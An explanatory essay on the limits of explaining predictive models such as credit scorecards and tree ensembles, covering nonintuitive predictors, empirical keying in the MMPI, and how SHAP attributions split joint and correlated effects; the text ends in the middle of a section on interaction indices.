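# The limits of explaining models whose predictive factors make no theoretical sense

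## How predictive models are built and what it means to explain one

A predictive model is a mathematical rule that turns recorded facts about a case into an estimate of something not yet known about it, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. Lenders' use of such models, known as credit scoring, began in the late 1950s at large retail stores and finance companies, and most of the largest American banks and card issuers had adopted it by the end of the 1970s, according to the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007). *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools* (Strandburg 2019) lists pretrial detention, sentencing, child welfare, hiring and tax audits among the decisions for which other institutions now use or consider such tools.

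People affected by these decisions often want to know the reasons for them, as do the officials and managers who have to defend them. The decisions are hardest to explain when a model relies on facts with no evident bearing on the outcome, such as the time someone filled in a form or the make of their phone. The field of explainable artificial intelligence develops methods for accounting for what models do. How much these methods can explain depends on how the model works, so it helps to begin with a simple one.

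### From past cases to a decision

Model builders start with past cases whose outcome they already know. For loans, they need the information available when each borrower applied and a record of what happened afterwards, including enough defaults to learn from (the Federal Reserve report gives 1,500 as a traditional minimum). Each recorded fact the model uses is a factor, also called a "feature", "variable" or "characteristic" in the technical literature. Fitting, or training, the model means searching for the numerical settings that bring its estimates closest to the known outcomes. A model can match the cases it was trained on and still fail on new ones, so builders hold some cases back and test it on those.

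Poretschkin and Naeven (2026), in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, built a scorecard, the classic points table of consumer lending, from a public file of 150,000 borrowers. They fitted it to 70 per cent of the borrowers and kept the rest for testing. The outcome to predict was a payment more than 90 days overdue. They discarded age and number of dependants on ethical grounds, and an algorithm then cut each remaining factor into ranges at the points that best separated defaulters from everyone else. Each range received a number, its weight of evidence: the logarithm of the share of all repayers who fall in the range divided by the share of all defaulters who do. A standard statistical method, logistic regression, then gave every factor a weight *w* and added the results:

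ln(odds of repayment) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

Here each *x* is the weight of evidence for the range the applicant falls into, and *b* is a constant. Finally, the researchers rescaled this sum into whole points, so that every additional 20 points doubles the odds of repayment.

Six factors made it into the finished card. Four of them are enough to follow an invented applicant through it.

| Factor | Applicant | Range on the card | Points | Lowest and highest possible |
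|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | 4,200 | 3,920.5 to 4,621.5 | −3 | −5 and +6 |
| Payments 30–59 days late in the last two years | 1 | 1 | −13 | −28 and +8 |
| Share of credit limit in use | 45% | 39.6% to 50% | +1 | −28 and +27 |
| Debt payments and living costs as a share of income | 38% | 34.6% to 42.3% | +1 | −5 and +8 |

The points total −14. With the researchers' chosen offset of 600, the score is 586. The lender then decides by comparing the score with a cutoff, which it sets to suit its business strategy. If this lender lends only at 600 or above, it turns the applicant down.

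The full card ranked borrowers in the test data well. Given one borrower who defaulted and one who did not, it ranked the two correctly about 85 per cent of the time.

The points for one factor depend on which other factors are on the card. When this factor was considered alone, borrowers with no 30-to-59-day delays had odds of repayment about four times as high as borrowers with one such delay. On the card, the difference is 21 points, which roughly doubles the odds. The rest of the difference is covered by the points for overlapping factors, such as longer delays and heavy use of credit. The Federal Reserve report also describes the opposite case, in which a factor that predicts poorly by itself can matter a good deal in combination with others. A cluster of factors here means a set that predicts an outcome jointly, even though single members may predict little or nothing.

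### Trees, ensembles and networks

In a scorecard, the points for late payment are the same whatever the applicant earns. In a decision tree, the effect of one factor can depend on another. A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions with a prediction at the end of each branch. The first question in a tree for the same loan might be whether the applicant has paid late. The next might be about credit use for applicants who have, and about income for those who have not. Credit use then affects the prediction only for applicants who have paid late. This is an interaction, a part of the model's output that depends on several factors together and cannot be written as a sum of their separate effects.

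The fitting algorithm uses the data to choose the question at each branching point. It compares possible cuts and keeps the one that leaves the two resulting groups least mixed in outcome. A common measure of mixture is entropy, which equals −p log p − (1−p) log(1−p) for a group in which a share *p* defaulted. Entropy is zero when all members had the same outcome and highest when half defaulted.

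A single small tree is easy to read but often not very accurate, so practitioners combine many. In a random forest, each tree grows from a different random sample of the cases, and the model averages their predictions. In gradient boosting, each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. A model of 500 trees with 64 end points each has 32,000 end points, and it combines 500 numbers to score one applicant. Each tree is still easy to read on its own, but no single tree determines the score.

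A neural network consists of layers of small units, each of which computes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives, applies a simple nonlinear function to the result and passes it on. The units in the middle layers therefore work with quantities that no designer chose and that may not match any concept we have a word for. Poretschkin and Naeven rank model types by how much the data shape the rule. In plain logistic regression, the data determine only the weights. In a tree, they also determine the structure, and in a network they go further and shape the quantities the rule uses.

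Foundation models for tables, a newer family, are not fitted separately to each task. A network already trained on other tables takes the past cases and the new one together as input and returns a prediction, so there are no weights fitted to the loan task for an examiner to inspect. *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026) covers seven of these models alongside tree ensembles, ordinary networks and logistic regression.

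Banks are more conservative than that list might suggest. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reports on workshops that European supervisors held with 13 banks, too few to represent the sector. The banks mainly used tree-based models for credit scoring, and they used neural networks mostly to detect fraud. None of them let a model go on learning after deployment, so the model to be explained does not keep changing. The supervisors' annex, the ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), adds that people still make most credit decisions with the model's support, but that decisions on small retail loans are often automated. It also reports that the banks had no common understanding of what "explainability" means in practice.

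### What counts as an explanation

Some of that confusion is avoidable, because the word covers several different things. A scorecard can serve as its own explanation. An ensemble or a network usually needs a post-hoc explanation, an account of the model's behaviour that a separate procedure produces after training. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Molnar, 2025) divides the post-hoc methods that work on any type of model into local and global ones. A local explanation concerns one prediction, such as this applicant's score of 586. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour across a whole set of cases, such as how scores tend to change as income rises.

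Two kinds of local explanation will come up often. The first, an attribution, gives each factor a number for its share in the decision. The scorecard's points column provides a simple version, with −13 for the late payment and −3 for income. Models with interactions need a more complex calculation, usually a formula from game theory named after Lloyd Shapley.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the case that would have reversed the decision. With no late payment, the applicant would have scored 607 and got the loan. Cutting credit use to 15 per cent of the limit would also have been enough, giving a score of 603. Moving to the highest income range alone would not have been enough, because the score would have been only 595. *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations for Scorecard modelling* (2021) points out that a computer can search efficiently for the best such change, because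 scorecards are small and their ranges are discrete.

If the lender told the applicant that their income was too low, most people would accept that explanation, but it would be a poor one because income lowered the score by 3 points and the late payment lowered it by 13. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper on models that process language, distinguish between faithful explanations, which correctly describe what the model computes, and plausible ones, which convince a human reader. An explanation can have either property without the other. Their example is a system with a component that writes out reasons for each decision and was trained on reasons that people wrote. Its text will tend to be convincing, but nothing in its training ties the text to how the system reached the decision. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation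 may be the worst case, since whoever receives it has no reason to look further.

Researchers have often measured plausibility anyway. In a second paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg note that researchers usually do so by comparing an explanation with what human annotators marked as important, or by asking people directly. Neither method involves checking the explanation against the model.

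That check takes only addition for a scorecard but is much harder for large models. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on explaining systems that generate text, describes faithfulness as an open validation problem: researchers cannot observe the decision process directly, so they rely on indirect tests whose results can vary by task or model.

### Three kinds of opacity and two questions

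The sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three kinds of opacity in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), two of which are not the subject here. One is deliberate secrecy, as when a company withholds its model as a trade secret. The other is lack of technical training, since most people cannot read code. Selbst and Barocas build on her division in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018) and argue that neither problem is unique to machine learning. A loan officer can also keep the grounds for a refusal secret, and many decisions made without computers require expert knowledge to follow. Both problems also have remedies in principle, since a court can order disclosure and an applicant can hire an expert.

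Burrell's third kind of opacity would survive both remedies, so even an expert with full access to the 500 trees would face it. It comes from a mismatch between mathematical optimisation in many dimensions and the way people reason. Fitting adjusts thousands or millions of settings together to reduce one measure of error. The procedure favours combinations that correspond to a concept or a familiar story only if the builders impose that condition. People can hold only a few considerations in mind at once and expect each of them to mean something. Selbst and Barocas split this problem further into rules too complex to follow (inscrutable models) and rules that one can read but not make sense of (nonintuitive ones).

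Scorecard builders have traditionally imposed such a condition. According to the Federal Reserve report, they choose factors partly by whether the implied relationship with repayment is reasonable. Poretschkin and Naeven likewise decided in advance which direction each factor should work in and gave a reason for it. For example, borrowers with more income have more money to pay with, so their risk should be lower. But they exempted borrowers with no income on file from this rule, as is normal practice. Oddly, the card gives these borrowers 3 points for income, while someone with 7,000 a month gets only 2. The invented applicant, with 4,200 a month, lost 3 points and would have scored 6 points higher with no income on file.

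The points reflect default rates in the fitting sample, where 5.5 per cent of the 20,723 borrowers with no recorded income defaulted, against 9 per cent of those with recorded incomes up to 4,000. Lenders may not have asked established customers what they earned, or the blanks may have come from a branch or product that happened to attract safer borrowers. These are guesses, and the card does not show which is correct. The reason matters to the lender because a pattern that depends on an office practice may disappear when the practice changes.

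Even when a clerk can add up a model's score by hand, explaining what the model does is different from explaining why the pattern it uses holds in the world. The model adds three points for a blank income field, which fully explains how it treats that field. Explaining why the pattern holds would require finding out how the lenders collected their records and who the borrowers were.

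## Rules too complex to follow and rules that make no sense

Selbst and Barocas call a model inscrutable when its rules are "so complex, numerous, and interdependent that they defy practical inspection", as in an ensemble of 500 trees. They call it nonintuitive when people can see which statistical relationships it relies on but cannot tell a sensible story to account for them. The three points for a blank income field are an example of a nonintuitive rule. Selbst and Barocas borrow another from the legal scholar Paul Ohm, who imagines marketers choosing which shoes to advertise to someone based on the fruit that person eats for breakfast.

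They chose the unusual word "nonintuitive" on purpose. An unintuitive result, as they use the term, surprises people but becomes easy to understand once someone explains it. A counterintuitive result contradicts what they expected. With a nonintuitive result, people have no basis for expecting anything, so even a careful reader may be unable to tell a discovery from a mistake.

### What makes a rule hard to follow

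Selbst and Barocas tie complexity to four mathematical properties: linearity, monotonicity, continuity and dimensionality. A relationship is linear if every equal step in a factor changes the output by the same amount, so someone who knows the effect of one extra late payment can work out the effect of three. It is monotonic if the output moves in only one direction as the factor rises. It is continuous if a small change in the factor never makes the output jump. Scorecards are discontinuous by design. On the card described earlier, using 39.5 per cent of the credit limit and using 39.7 per cent fall into different ranges, and the points can jump at the boundary.

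Dimensionality is the number of factors. People can picture two or three on a graph but no more, and the number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of factors. Ten factors form 1,013 groups of two or more, and twenty form more than a million. A model may use only some of them, but a person reading it has to find out which.

These properties affect a person's ability to run the model mentally, which the computer scientist Zachary Lipton calls simulatability. A person can simulate the whole model if they can work out the correct output for any combination of inputs, or part of it if they know only how changes in a few factors affect the output. Selbst and Barocas admit that this is a flat, functional idea of understanding, since a person could simulate a model without knowing why it works. They treat it as a minimum, and call a model inscrutable when it is too complex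 for people to simulate.

Taken literally, the test is too strict. Few people could memorise the ranges on a six-factor scorecard, yet a clerk with a printed copy can score any applicant in a minute. Allowing paper and a pencil seems more useful. Even then, the test does not cover the difficulty caused by quantities inside a neural network that match no human concept. Selbst and Barocas consider this less pressing in fields such as credit, where experts usually define the factors by hand.

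### A table anyone can read

Taylor (1980), in *Meeting the Equal Credit Opportunity Act's Specificity Requirement*, described a real credit-scoring system that gave points for time at the applicant's present address. Applicants who had lived there for less than 6 months got 39 points. Those who had lived there from 6 months up to 1 year 5 months got 30, and those in the next band, up to 3 years 5 months, got 27. Applicants could not get back to 39 until they had lived there for 7 years 6 months.

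Selbst and Barocas cite this system as an example of complexity, and it does break the conditions of linearity, monotonicity and continuity. They were concerned with what a lender could tell a refused applicant, since a short account of the whole system would leave things out and a full one would overwhelm the applicant. But the residence rule taken alone easily passes the simulation test, because a person only has to find the row and read off the number. The rule is puzzling because someone who moved in last month gets 12 points more than someone who has lived at the same address for two years. Most people would expect a long stay to count as a sign of stability, and the table fits that expectation from seven and a half years on.

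Explanations are easy to invent. Many recent movers may have just taken better jobs. Loan officers may have accepted new arrivals only when the rest of the application was strong, which would make the recent movers with repayment records an unusually good group. Or the 39 points may offset points that recent movers lose elsewhere on the card, such as for having been in their job only a short time. As with the blank income field, the table does not show which guess is right.

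In *Will Lending Decisions Be Based on Consumer Use of Capital Letters?*, Sovern recalls a 1982 article about an even stranger system, which scored the first letter of the applicant's surname. He compares it with newer lending firms that look at whether people fill in forms entirely in capitals and how long they spend reading the terms and conditions.

Complexity and strangeness can occur together or apart, as four examples show.

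| | The link to repayment makes sense | The link to repayment makes no sense |
|---|---|---|
| **A person can follow the rule** | A scorecard that deducts points for late payments | The residence points that Taylor reported |
| **The rule is too complex to follow** | 500 trees using income, debts and late payments | 500 trees using the hour of application, the make of phone and typing habits |

Selbst and Barocas hold that nothing can be intuitive about a model that cannot be interrogated at all. On that view no inscrutable model makes sense, including the ensemble that uses income, debts and late payments. The ensemble's factors can still make sense one at a time, and its builders can force some of its behaviour to be sensible, for example by ensuring that an extra late payment never lowers the estimated risk. But nobody can vouch for the whole model, because its trees may treat some combination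 of income and debt in a way that no lender would defend if it came to light.

The two problems also need different remedies. Selbst and Barocas argue that inscrutability calls for a usable description of the rules, while nonintuitiveness calls for a satisfying account of why the rules are what they are. A lender could replace the trees that use phones and typing habits with a short scorecard built on the same factors. Its staff could then follow the rule, but they would know, for example, that a certain make of phone is worth nine points without knowing why. If the lender instead kept the trees and dropped the strange factors, the inputs would make sense but the staff still could not follow the rule.

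### What it means to make sense

People who complain that a pattern makes no sense may want different things. The least demanding is face validity, the social scientists' term for when a measure seems credible because it fits what people already believe about the subject. Late payments, unlike surname initials, have face validity as a sign of future default.

Others want a causal story that explains how the factor, or something behind it, brings about the outcome. A pattern can have a causal story even if it lacks face validity. Selbst and Barocas describe a study by Rich Caruana and colleagues of a model that predicted complications from pneumonia. The model associated asthma with a lower risk of death, and the patients with asthma had in fact done better, though the pattern looked wrong to anyone who knew the two diseases. These patients monitored their breathing and so came to hospital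 earlier, and the staff gave them faster and more focused treatment because they considered them high-risk.

A third possibility is that the factor belongs to a known construct, such as anxiety or intelligence: a trait that researchers cannot observe directly and infer from many signs. The usual statistical tool for this is factor analysis. (Its "factors" are the underlying traits, not the inputs to a model, so "trait" is the safer word here.) Revelle (2024), in *The seductive beauty of latent variable models*, gives the basic equation:

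X = λθ + ε

Here *X* is a person's answer to one test question, *θ* is the person's level of the trait, *λ* is how strongly the answer reflects the trait, and *ε* is random disturbance. When all the variables are standardized, two questions with *λ* of 0.6 and 0.5 will correlate at 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 only because both reflect the same trait. Among people with the same level of the trait, the correlation disappears. The questions cluster because they are signs of one trait, and a researcher could replace any of them with an equally good sign.

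A cluster that merely predicts has no such core. Fitting weights its members only for how well they predict the outcome together, and they need not correlate with each other. Often it is better if they do not. Suppose that two questions each correlate at 0.3 with the outcome and at *c* with each other. The best weighted sum of the two then accounts for this share of the variation in the outcome:

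R² = 2 × 0.3² / (1 + c)

If the questions are unrelated, the share is 18 per cent. If they correlate at 0.8, as two close signs of one trait might, it is 10 per cent, barely more than the 9 per cent for either question alone. A procedure that searches for accuracy therefore tends to combine unlike questions, so the members of the cluster may have nothing in common.

Answers to test questions also contain stable information that the trait does not cover. Revelle examined nine questions about impulsivity whose answers correlated with each other at only 0.11 on average. When people answered the same question again several weeks later, their two answers correlated at 0.52. If everything apart from a shared trait were random noise, the second correlation should have been about as low as the first. Each question evidently also measures something lasting that is specific to that question. A trait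 score is meant to average this out, but a predictive model can use it even if nobody has a name for it.

Revelle, who has spent a career in this field, calls the traits that factor analysis yields "convenient fictions", one of several ways to organise a table of correlations. On that view, assigning a question to a construct does not reveal what produces the answers, but it does help people reason about them. If a question measures anxiety, earlier research on anxiety suggests where else the answer should predict behaviour and where it should not, whereas people have no such guidance for the residence points.

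### The case for test items that make no sense

Psychologists argued about predictors that made no theoretical sense decades before machine learning made them common. Early personality questionnaires used statements that their writers thought would reveal a trait. The results looked right but often agreed poorly with outside evidence, and people could easily slant their answers. In the early 1940s, Starke Hathaway and J. C. McKinley took a different approach with the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a long list of statements that people marked as true or false of themselves.

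Their method, empirical keying, starts with a group of patients who share a diagnosis and a comparison group without it. Both groups respond to the same statements, and the researchers keep the ones that the groups answer differently, regardless of what the statements are about. Anyone who later takes the test scores a point for each answer that matches the patients' typical one. Pearson lists 60 statements on the MMPI's depression scale and 78 on its schizophrenia scale. The W. W. Norton textbook chapter *Personality Tests* gives "I prefer a shower to a bath" as an example of an MMPI item whose literal answer does not interest the tester.

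Paul Meehl, a young psychologist at Minnesota, gave a theoretical defence in 1945. According to a University of Minnesota history of the MMPI (2022), he held that an answer is itself a form of verbal behaviour, and that researchers can establish by observation what it correlates with outside the test. Lilienfeld and Waller (2005), in *A Great Pioneer of Clinical Science Remembered*, quote his best-known example, in which answering "false" to "I sometimes tease animals" counted towards a score for depression. Meehl called this "theoretically mysterious" and was content to leave the explanation for later.

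Meehl justified this patience by arguing that writing good items from theory requires knowing how a person's inner life shapes their answers, and that nobody knew enough about this. The weak record of the older questionnaires seemed to support him.

A 1971 critique by D. N. Jackson and a substantial body of evidence later undercut that premise by showing that tests written purely from theory could also be valid. In 1972 Meehl changed his mind and wanted each item to make "content-theoretical sense to a sophisticated theorist", if only after the fact. He called his earlier position "half-right", because he still believed that the final test of an item was whether the data supported it. The evidence that Lilienfeld and Waller cite for his reversal shows that items that make theoretical sense can work, but not that items must make sense to work.

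Meehl's new reason for wanting theory was that psychologists should consider which bets are reasonable before looking at the data. An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. A researcher screens 500 statements for a link with depression. A theorist would have picked 100 of them in advance, and half of those have a real link. Only one in twenty of the other 400 does. The screening catches 80 per cent of the real links and wrongly passes 5 per cent of the statements without one.

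Among the theorist's 100 items, about 40 real links and two or three false ones pass, so about 94 per cent of the passes are genuine. Among the other 400, 16 real links and 19 false ones pass, so only 46 per cent are genuine. The same statistical result therefore deserves much less trust when the item makes no sense. The researcher can also remove most false links without theory, by using new patients to rescreen the items that passed. This raises the genuine share among the senseless items to about 93 per cent. A lender with data on 150,000 borrowers can largely rule out chance in this way.

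New cases from the same source cannot show whether a pattern will last when circumstances change. Jane Loevinger, whose side Meehl took in 1972, made a version of this argument in 1957. She borrowed a comparison from the economist Jacob Marschak, who said that people who want to know how long an egg takes to boil should boil one or two and leave the chemistry of proteins to those who want to do new things. She thought that psychologists faced few decisions like the egg and many in which deeper knowledge would help. Revelle replies that boiling an egg is sometimes more useful than years of chemistry.

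Both have a point, and much depends on how closely the next decision resembles past ones. A lender that makes the same kind of loan to the same kind of customer year after year has little need to know why the residence points predict repayment. If it opens in another country or starts taking applications by phone, it needs to know whether those points reflected something about borrowers or about its old branches.

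### How far to trust a sensible story

Many critics of machine learning blame the problem on correlation and want models to rest on causes instead. Selbst and Barocas doubt that causal models would produce rules people find sensible. What someone does on a given day may depend on mood, sleep, food and deliberate choice, and careful experiments can reveal causal relationships as complex and unexpected as any correlation in a lender's records.

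They then argue that the only advantage of a causal model in such cases would be more reliable predictions. This understates the value of causal knowledge, which also shows which changes will break a pattern, whether or not the cause is intuitive. A hospital that knew its asthma patients survived pneumonia because they were treated promptly would also know that sending them home as low-risk cases would break the pattern.

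A more damaging objection is that people readily accept false stories. Selbst and Barocas give an example from their own experience. Marco Ribeiro and colleagues had found that a network trained to tell wolves from huskies relied mainly on whether there was snow in the picture. The explanation seems obvious, since photographers are more likely to find wolves in snowy places. But when Selbst and Barocas were writing about the case from memory, they disagreed over which animal had been in the snow and had to look it up. They concluded that the story would have been just as convincing the other way round.

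One company found that employees who had installed their own web browser stayed longer in their jobs. Its chief analytics officer suggested that these people are informed consumers who make active choices, but he also acknowledged that the link might be a coincidence. If those employees had left sooner, someone could have said that people who tinker with their tools are restless. Since either result could have been explained this way, the officer's explanation gives no reason to believe the link is real.

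Lenders relied on such stories long before they had scoring models. According to The Independent's *Lenders know the score*, old-school American credit managers refused to lend to beauticians, bartenders and barbers. *Managing Credit Risk Means Getting the Right Mix*, an industry commentary in American Banker, argues that Federal Reserve Governor Lindsey's rejection for a Toys "R" Us card became news only because people assumed that a well-paid white man with no reported late payments must be the best possible risk. A thorough analysis, it says, might rate a single mother from a minority, with a quarter of his salary and a couple of minor late payments, as the safer borrower.

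People also tend to protect an explanation they like. Dunnette (1966) quotes the geologist T. C. Chamberlin's warning that anyone who has offered a satisfying explanation begins, without noticing, to select the facts that fit it and neglect the rest. A lender that has to give a reason for the residence points will find one, so requiring an explanation for every factor could make a model look better founded without making it so.

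Intuition is still useful because people know a great deal that is not in the training data, which is how they spotted the asthma pattern. Selbst and Barocas consider what would have happened if the model had relied on skin cancer instead. An expert could neither have explained the link nor dismissed it as an error. Machine learning can add most to what people already know by finding patterns like this, but intuition helps least in judging them. For such cases, Selbst and Barocas would look to records of how the builders made the model.

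In the meantime, someone has to decide whether the pattern stays in the model. The engineers in these examples looked for patterns that were plainly wrong and left the merely strange ones alone. Some legal scholars would exclude a strange pattern unless its user can justify it. A lender that follows the engineers' approach keeps some accidents of its records along with real discoveries. Under the stricter rule, it loses some of those discoveries and may still keep a false pattern that happens to have a plausible explanation.

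## Why joint effects cannot be divided among single factors

The residence points and the blank income field are strange, but each involves a single factor that a lender can inspect and remove. Other models rely on combinations of factors, none of which looks odd or predicts much alone. An attribution still has to give each factor its own number, which means dividing a joint effect that has no separate parts.

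### Splitting a score into separate and joint effects

Any score equals a sum of effects that involve one factor, two factors, three factors and so on. Statisticians call this a functional decomposition. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, use it to compare methods of explanation:

F(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼₖ(xᵢ, xⱼ, xₖ) + …

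The constant f₀ is the average score over all applicants. The single effect fᵢ is how far this average moves when factor *i* is fixed at the applicant's value and the other factors still vary. The pair effect fᵢⱼ is how far the average moves when both factors are fixed, minus their two single effects. The same method gives the effects of larger groups. Interactions are the nonzero terms for two or more factors, and a scorecard has none.

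With 20 factors, there are 20 single effects, 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and 4,845 groups of four. Groups of every size, plus the constant, make 1,048,576 terms. An attribution has to summarize all of them except the constant in 20 numbers, one per factor.

### Two facts and one score

Suppose a lender's risk score depends on whether someone applied at night and whether they used an old phone. The score is 1, meaning high risk, when exactly one of these is true, and 0 otherwise. Computer scientists call this rule an "exclusive or". Each fact is true of half of all applicants, independently of the other.

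Neither fact alone helps predict the score. Half of the night-time applicants score 1, and so do half of the daytime applicants. The same is true of applicants with old and new phones. *Explaining the data or explaining a model?* (2020) reports that several standard measures of pairwise dependence are all zero for this rule. In the functional decomposition, the constant is 0.5, both single effects are zero, and the pair effect is +0.5 or −0.5.

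Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, which has become a default method of attribution. It uses the Shapley formula, originally a way to divide the winnings of a game among players who cooperate:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here *n* is the number of factors, and the sum runs over every group *S* that leaves out factor *i*. *v(S)* is the average score when the factors in *S* take the applicant's values and the others vary. The formula is equivalent to revealing the applicant's values one at a time, noting how much the average score changes when factor *i* is revealed, and averaging this change over every possible order.

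An applicant who applied at night on a new phone is case (1,0), where 1 means "yes" to each fact. Before either fact is known, the average score is 0.5. Revealing the hour leaves it at 0.5, because half of the night-time applicants have old phones and score 0. Revealing the phone then raises it to 1, so in this order the hour contributes nothing and the phone contributes 0.5. In the opposite order, the contributions are swapped. Averaged over the two orders, each fact contributes +0.25, and 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.25 gives the correct score of 1.

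For someone who applied at night on an old phone, case (1,1), the score is 0 and the same calculation gives each fact −0.25. Applying at night therefore counts towards high risk for one applicant and against it for the other.

Now compare a second model, which has no interaction at all:

score = 0.5 + 0.5 (x₁ − x₂)

Here x₁ is 1 for a night-time application and x₂ is 1 for an old phone. Each cell below gives the score, followed by the SHAP values for the hour and the phone.

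| Applicant | Exactly-one rule | Additive model |
|---|---|---|
| Night, new phone (1,0) | 1 (+0.25, +0.25) | 1 (+0.25, +0.25) |
| Day, old phone (0,1) | 1 (+0.25, +0.25) | 0 (−0.25, −0.25) |
| Night, old phone (1,1) | 0 (−0.25, −0.25) | 0.5 (+0.25, −0.25) |
| Day, new phone (0,0) | 0 (−0.25, −0.25) | 0.5 (−0.25, +0.25) |

At (1,0) the two models give the same score and the same attribution, but they disagree about every other applicant. If the night-time applicant reapplied by day with an old phone, the additive model would lower the score from 1 to 0, while the exactly-one rule would leave it at 1. The applicant cannot tell from the explanation which model they face. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that SHAP explanations are not informative for decision trees of unlimited depth.

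### Where the quarter comes from

Switching either fact alone moves this applicant's score by a full point, although the figure of 0.25 looks like a modest effect. Another way to set up an attribution is to compare the applicant with one other person at a time. If the other person applied by day on a new phone and scored 0, the hour accounts for the entire difference, since both used new phones. If the other person applied at night on an old phone and also scored 0, the phone accounts for all of it. If the other person differs in both respects, the two scores are equal and each fact gets zero.

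SHAP averages over these comparisons and one with an identical applicant. The hour gets 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the phone gets 0, 1, 0 and 0, so each averages 0.25, although neither gets 0.25 in any single comparison.

The same thing happens in larger models. For three independent factors, *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) writes out the formula in terms of the functional decomposition, and it simplifies to

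φ₁ = f₁ + ½ f₁₂ + ½ f₁₃ + ⅓ f₁₂₃

The method adds each factor's single effect to an equal share of every joint effect the factor takes part in. Nobody can recover the separate terms from the total.

*Shapley Sets* (2023) gives an example in which dividing a joint effect among single factors misleads. A score equals x₁ + 2x₂x₃, the factors are independent with averages of zero, and an applicant has a value of 1 for each. Dividing the applicant's score of 3 among the factors gives each a share of 1. But setting x₁ to its average of zero lowers the score by 1, while setting either x₂ or x₃ to zero lowers it by 2.

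The problem is worse for products of several factors. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) show in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that when a score is the product of *d* independent factors with averages of zero, Shapley values give each factor exactly 1/*d* of the score, whatever the factor's own value. If two factors are 10 and 0.1, the score is 1 and each gets 0.5.

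One can defend the equal split as fair, because neither factor in a pair produces the joint effect without the other. Shapley's formula is also the only one that satisfies these conditions: factors that contribute equally get equal shares, a factor that contributes nothing gets nothing, and the shares for the sum of two games equal the sum of the shares for each. Kumar and colleagues note that game theorists have called this last condition, additivity, "not nearly so innocent as the other two".

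They show that without additivity, every factor that affects a linear model could be given the same share, which would be useless. Additivity rules this out, and SHAP then recovers the weights of a linear model sensibly, but it still gives every factor in a product the same share. The formula divides credit fairly, but someone who has to answer for a model usually needs to know how the score would change if the factors had other values, and a fair division does not show that.

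### What changes when factors are correlated

So far the factors have been independent, but in real records they seldom are. To compute *v(S)*, an analyst must fill in values for the factors outside *S*, commonly in one of two ways. Marginal averaging takes these values from all applicants, while conditional averaging takes them only from applicants who share the known facts. The two averages agree when the factors are independent and usually differ when they are not. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of such methods, treats the choice between them as often the most consequential one in a Shapley attribution.

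*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) illustrates the difference with a model that uses only one of two correlated factors. In a lending version of this example, the model gives a score of 1 to applicants with a permanent job and 0 to everyone else, regardless of where they live. Half of all applicants have a permanent job, and half live in the east of the city. Ninety per cent of applicants either live in the east and have a permanent job or live in the west and do not have one.

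An applicant has a permanent job and lives in the east. Marginal averaging attributes +0.5 to the job and zero to the district. With conditional averaging, learning that someone lives in the east raises the expected score from 0.5 to 0.9, and the final attribution is +0.3 for the job and +0.2 for the district, even though the district played no part in the decision.

Conditional averaging can give a share of a prediction to a factor the model does not use. Kumar and colleagues report that some researchers consider this paradoxical. Others want this result, because it can reveal a proxy. If a lender has removed ethnicity from a model but kept a district that stands in for it, marginal averaging will give ethnicity exactly zero, while conditional averaging can give it a share.

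But conditional shares also depend on which factors the analyst lists. Suppose, in the night-time applicant's case, that the lender's records contain both the phone's age and its software version, which always match. The model behaves as before, but conditional averaging now covers three listed factors instead of two. The hour's share rises from 0.25 to about 0.33, while the phone's age and software version get about 0.08 each. Their combined share is about 0.17, down from 0.25 for the phone before. Kumar and colleagues derive the general result and point out that two fairness audits of the same model could reach different figures because they list different factors.

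Marginal averaging, by contrast, can create applicants who could not exist, because it combines one applicant's known values with other people's values for the remaining factors. If a model uses income, debt and the ratio of debt to income, the procedure may produce someone with an income of 4,000, a debt of 1,000 and a ratio of 80 per cent. No such case appeared in the training data, so the model's output there reflects how it happens to extrapolate, yet the procedure still uses that output to explain the prediction for a real applicant.

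Kumar and colleagues call the choice a catch-22. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) replied that the right choice depends on the purpose, and found that one average worked better for credit risk and the other for biological discovery. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) makes a similar point about a health model that might use either weight or body mass index. Marginal averaging helps with debugging because it shows which of the two the model uses, while conditional averaging spreads the credit over both, which reveals hidden dependencies.

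This seems right, and it is a reason for a lender that must report what its model does to use marginal averaging. Marginal averaging is also more convenient, because an exact conditional calculation requires a separate distribution for every possible group of known factors, and the analyst has to estimate these with further models. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP, the version of SHAP for tree ensembles, use marginal averaging by default.

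How easy a variant is to read does not show whether it is the better choice. One variant treats every missing factor as independent of all the others, which produces even more applicants who could not exist. Analysts in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) rated this variant the clearest.

### Measuring interactions directly

An analyst can also stop dividing joint effects and report them as they are. An interaction index gives a number to a group of factors. For a pair, the basic quantity is

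v(both) − v(first only) − v(second only) + v(neither)

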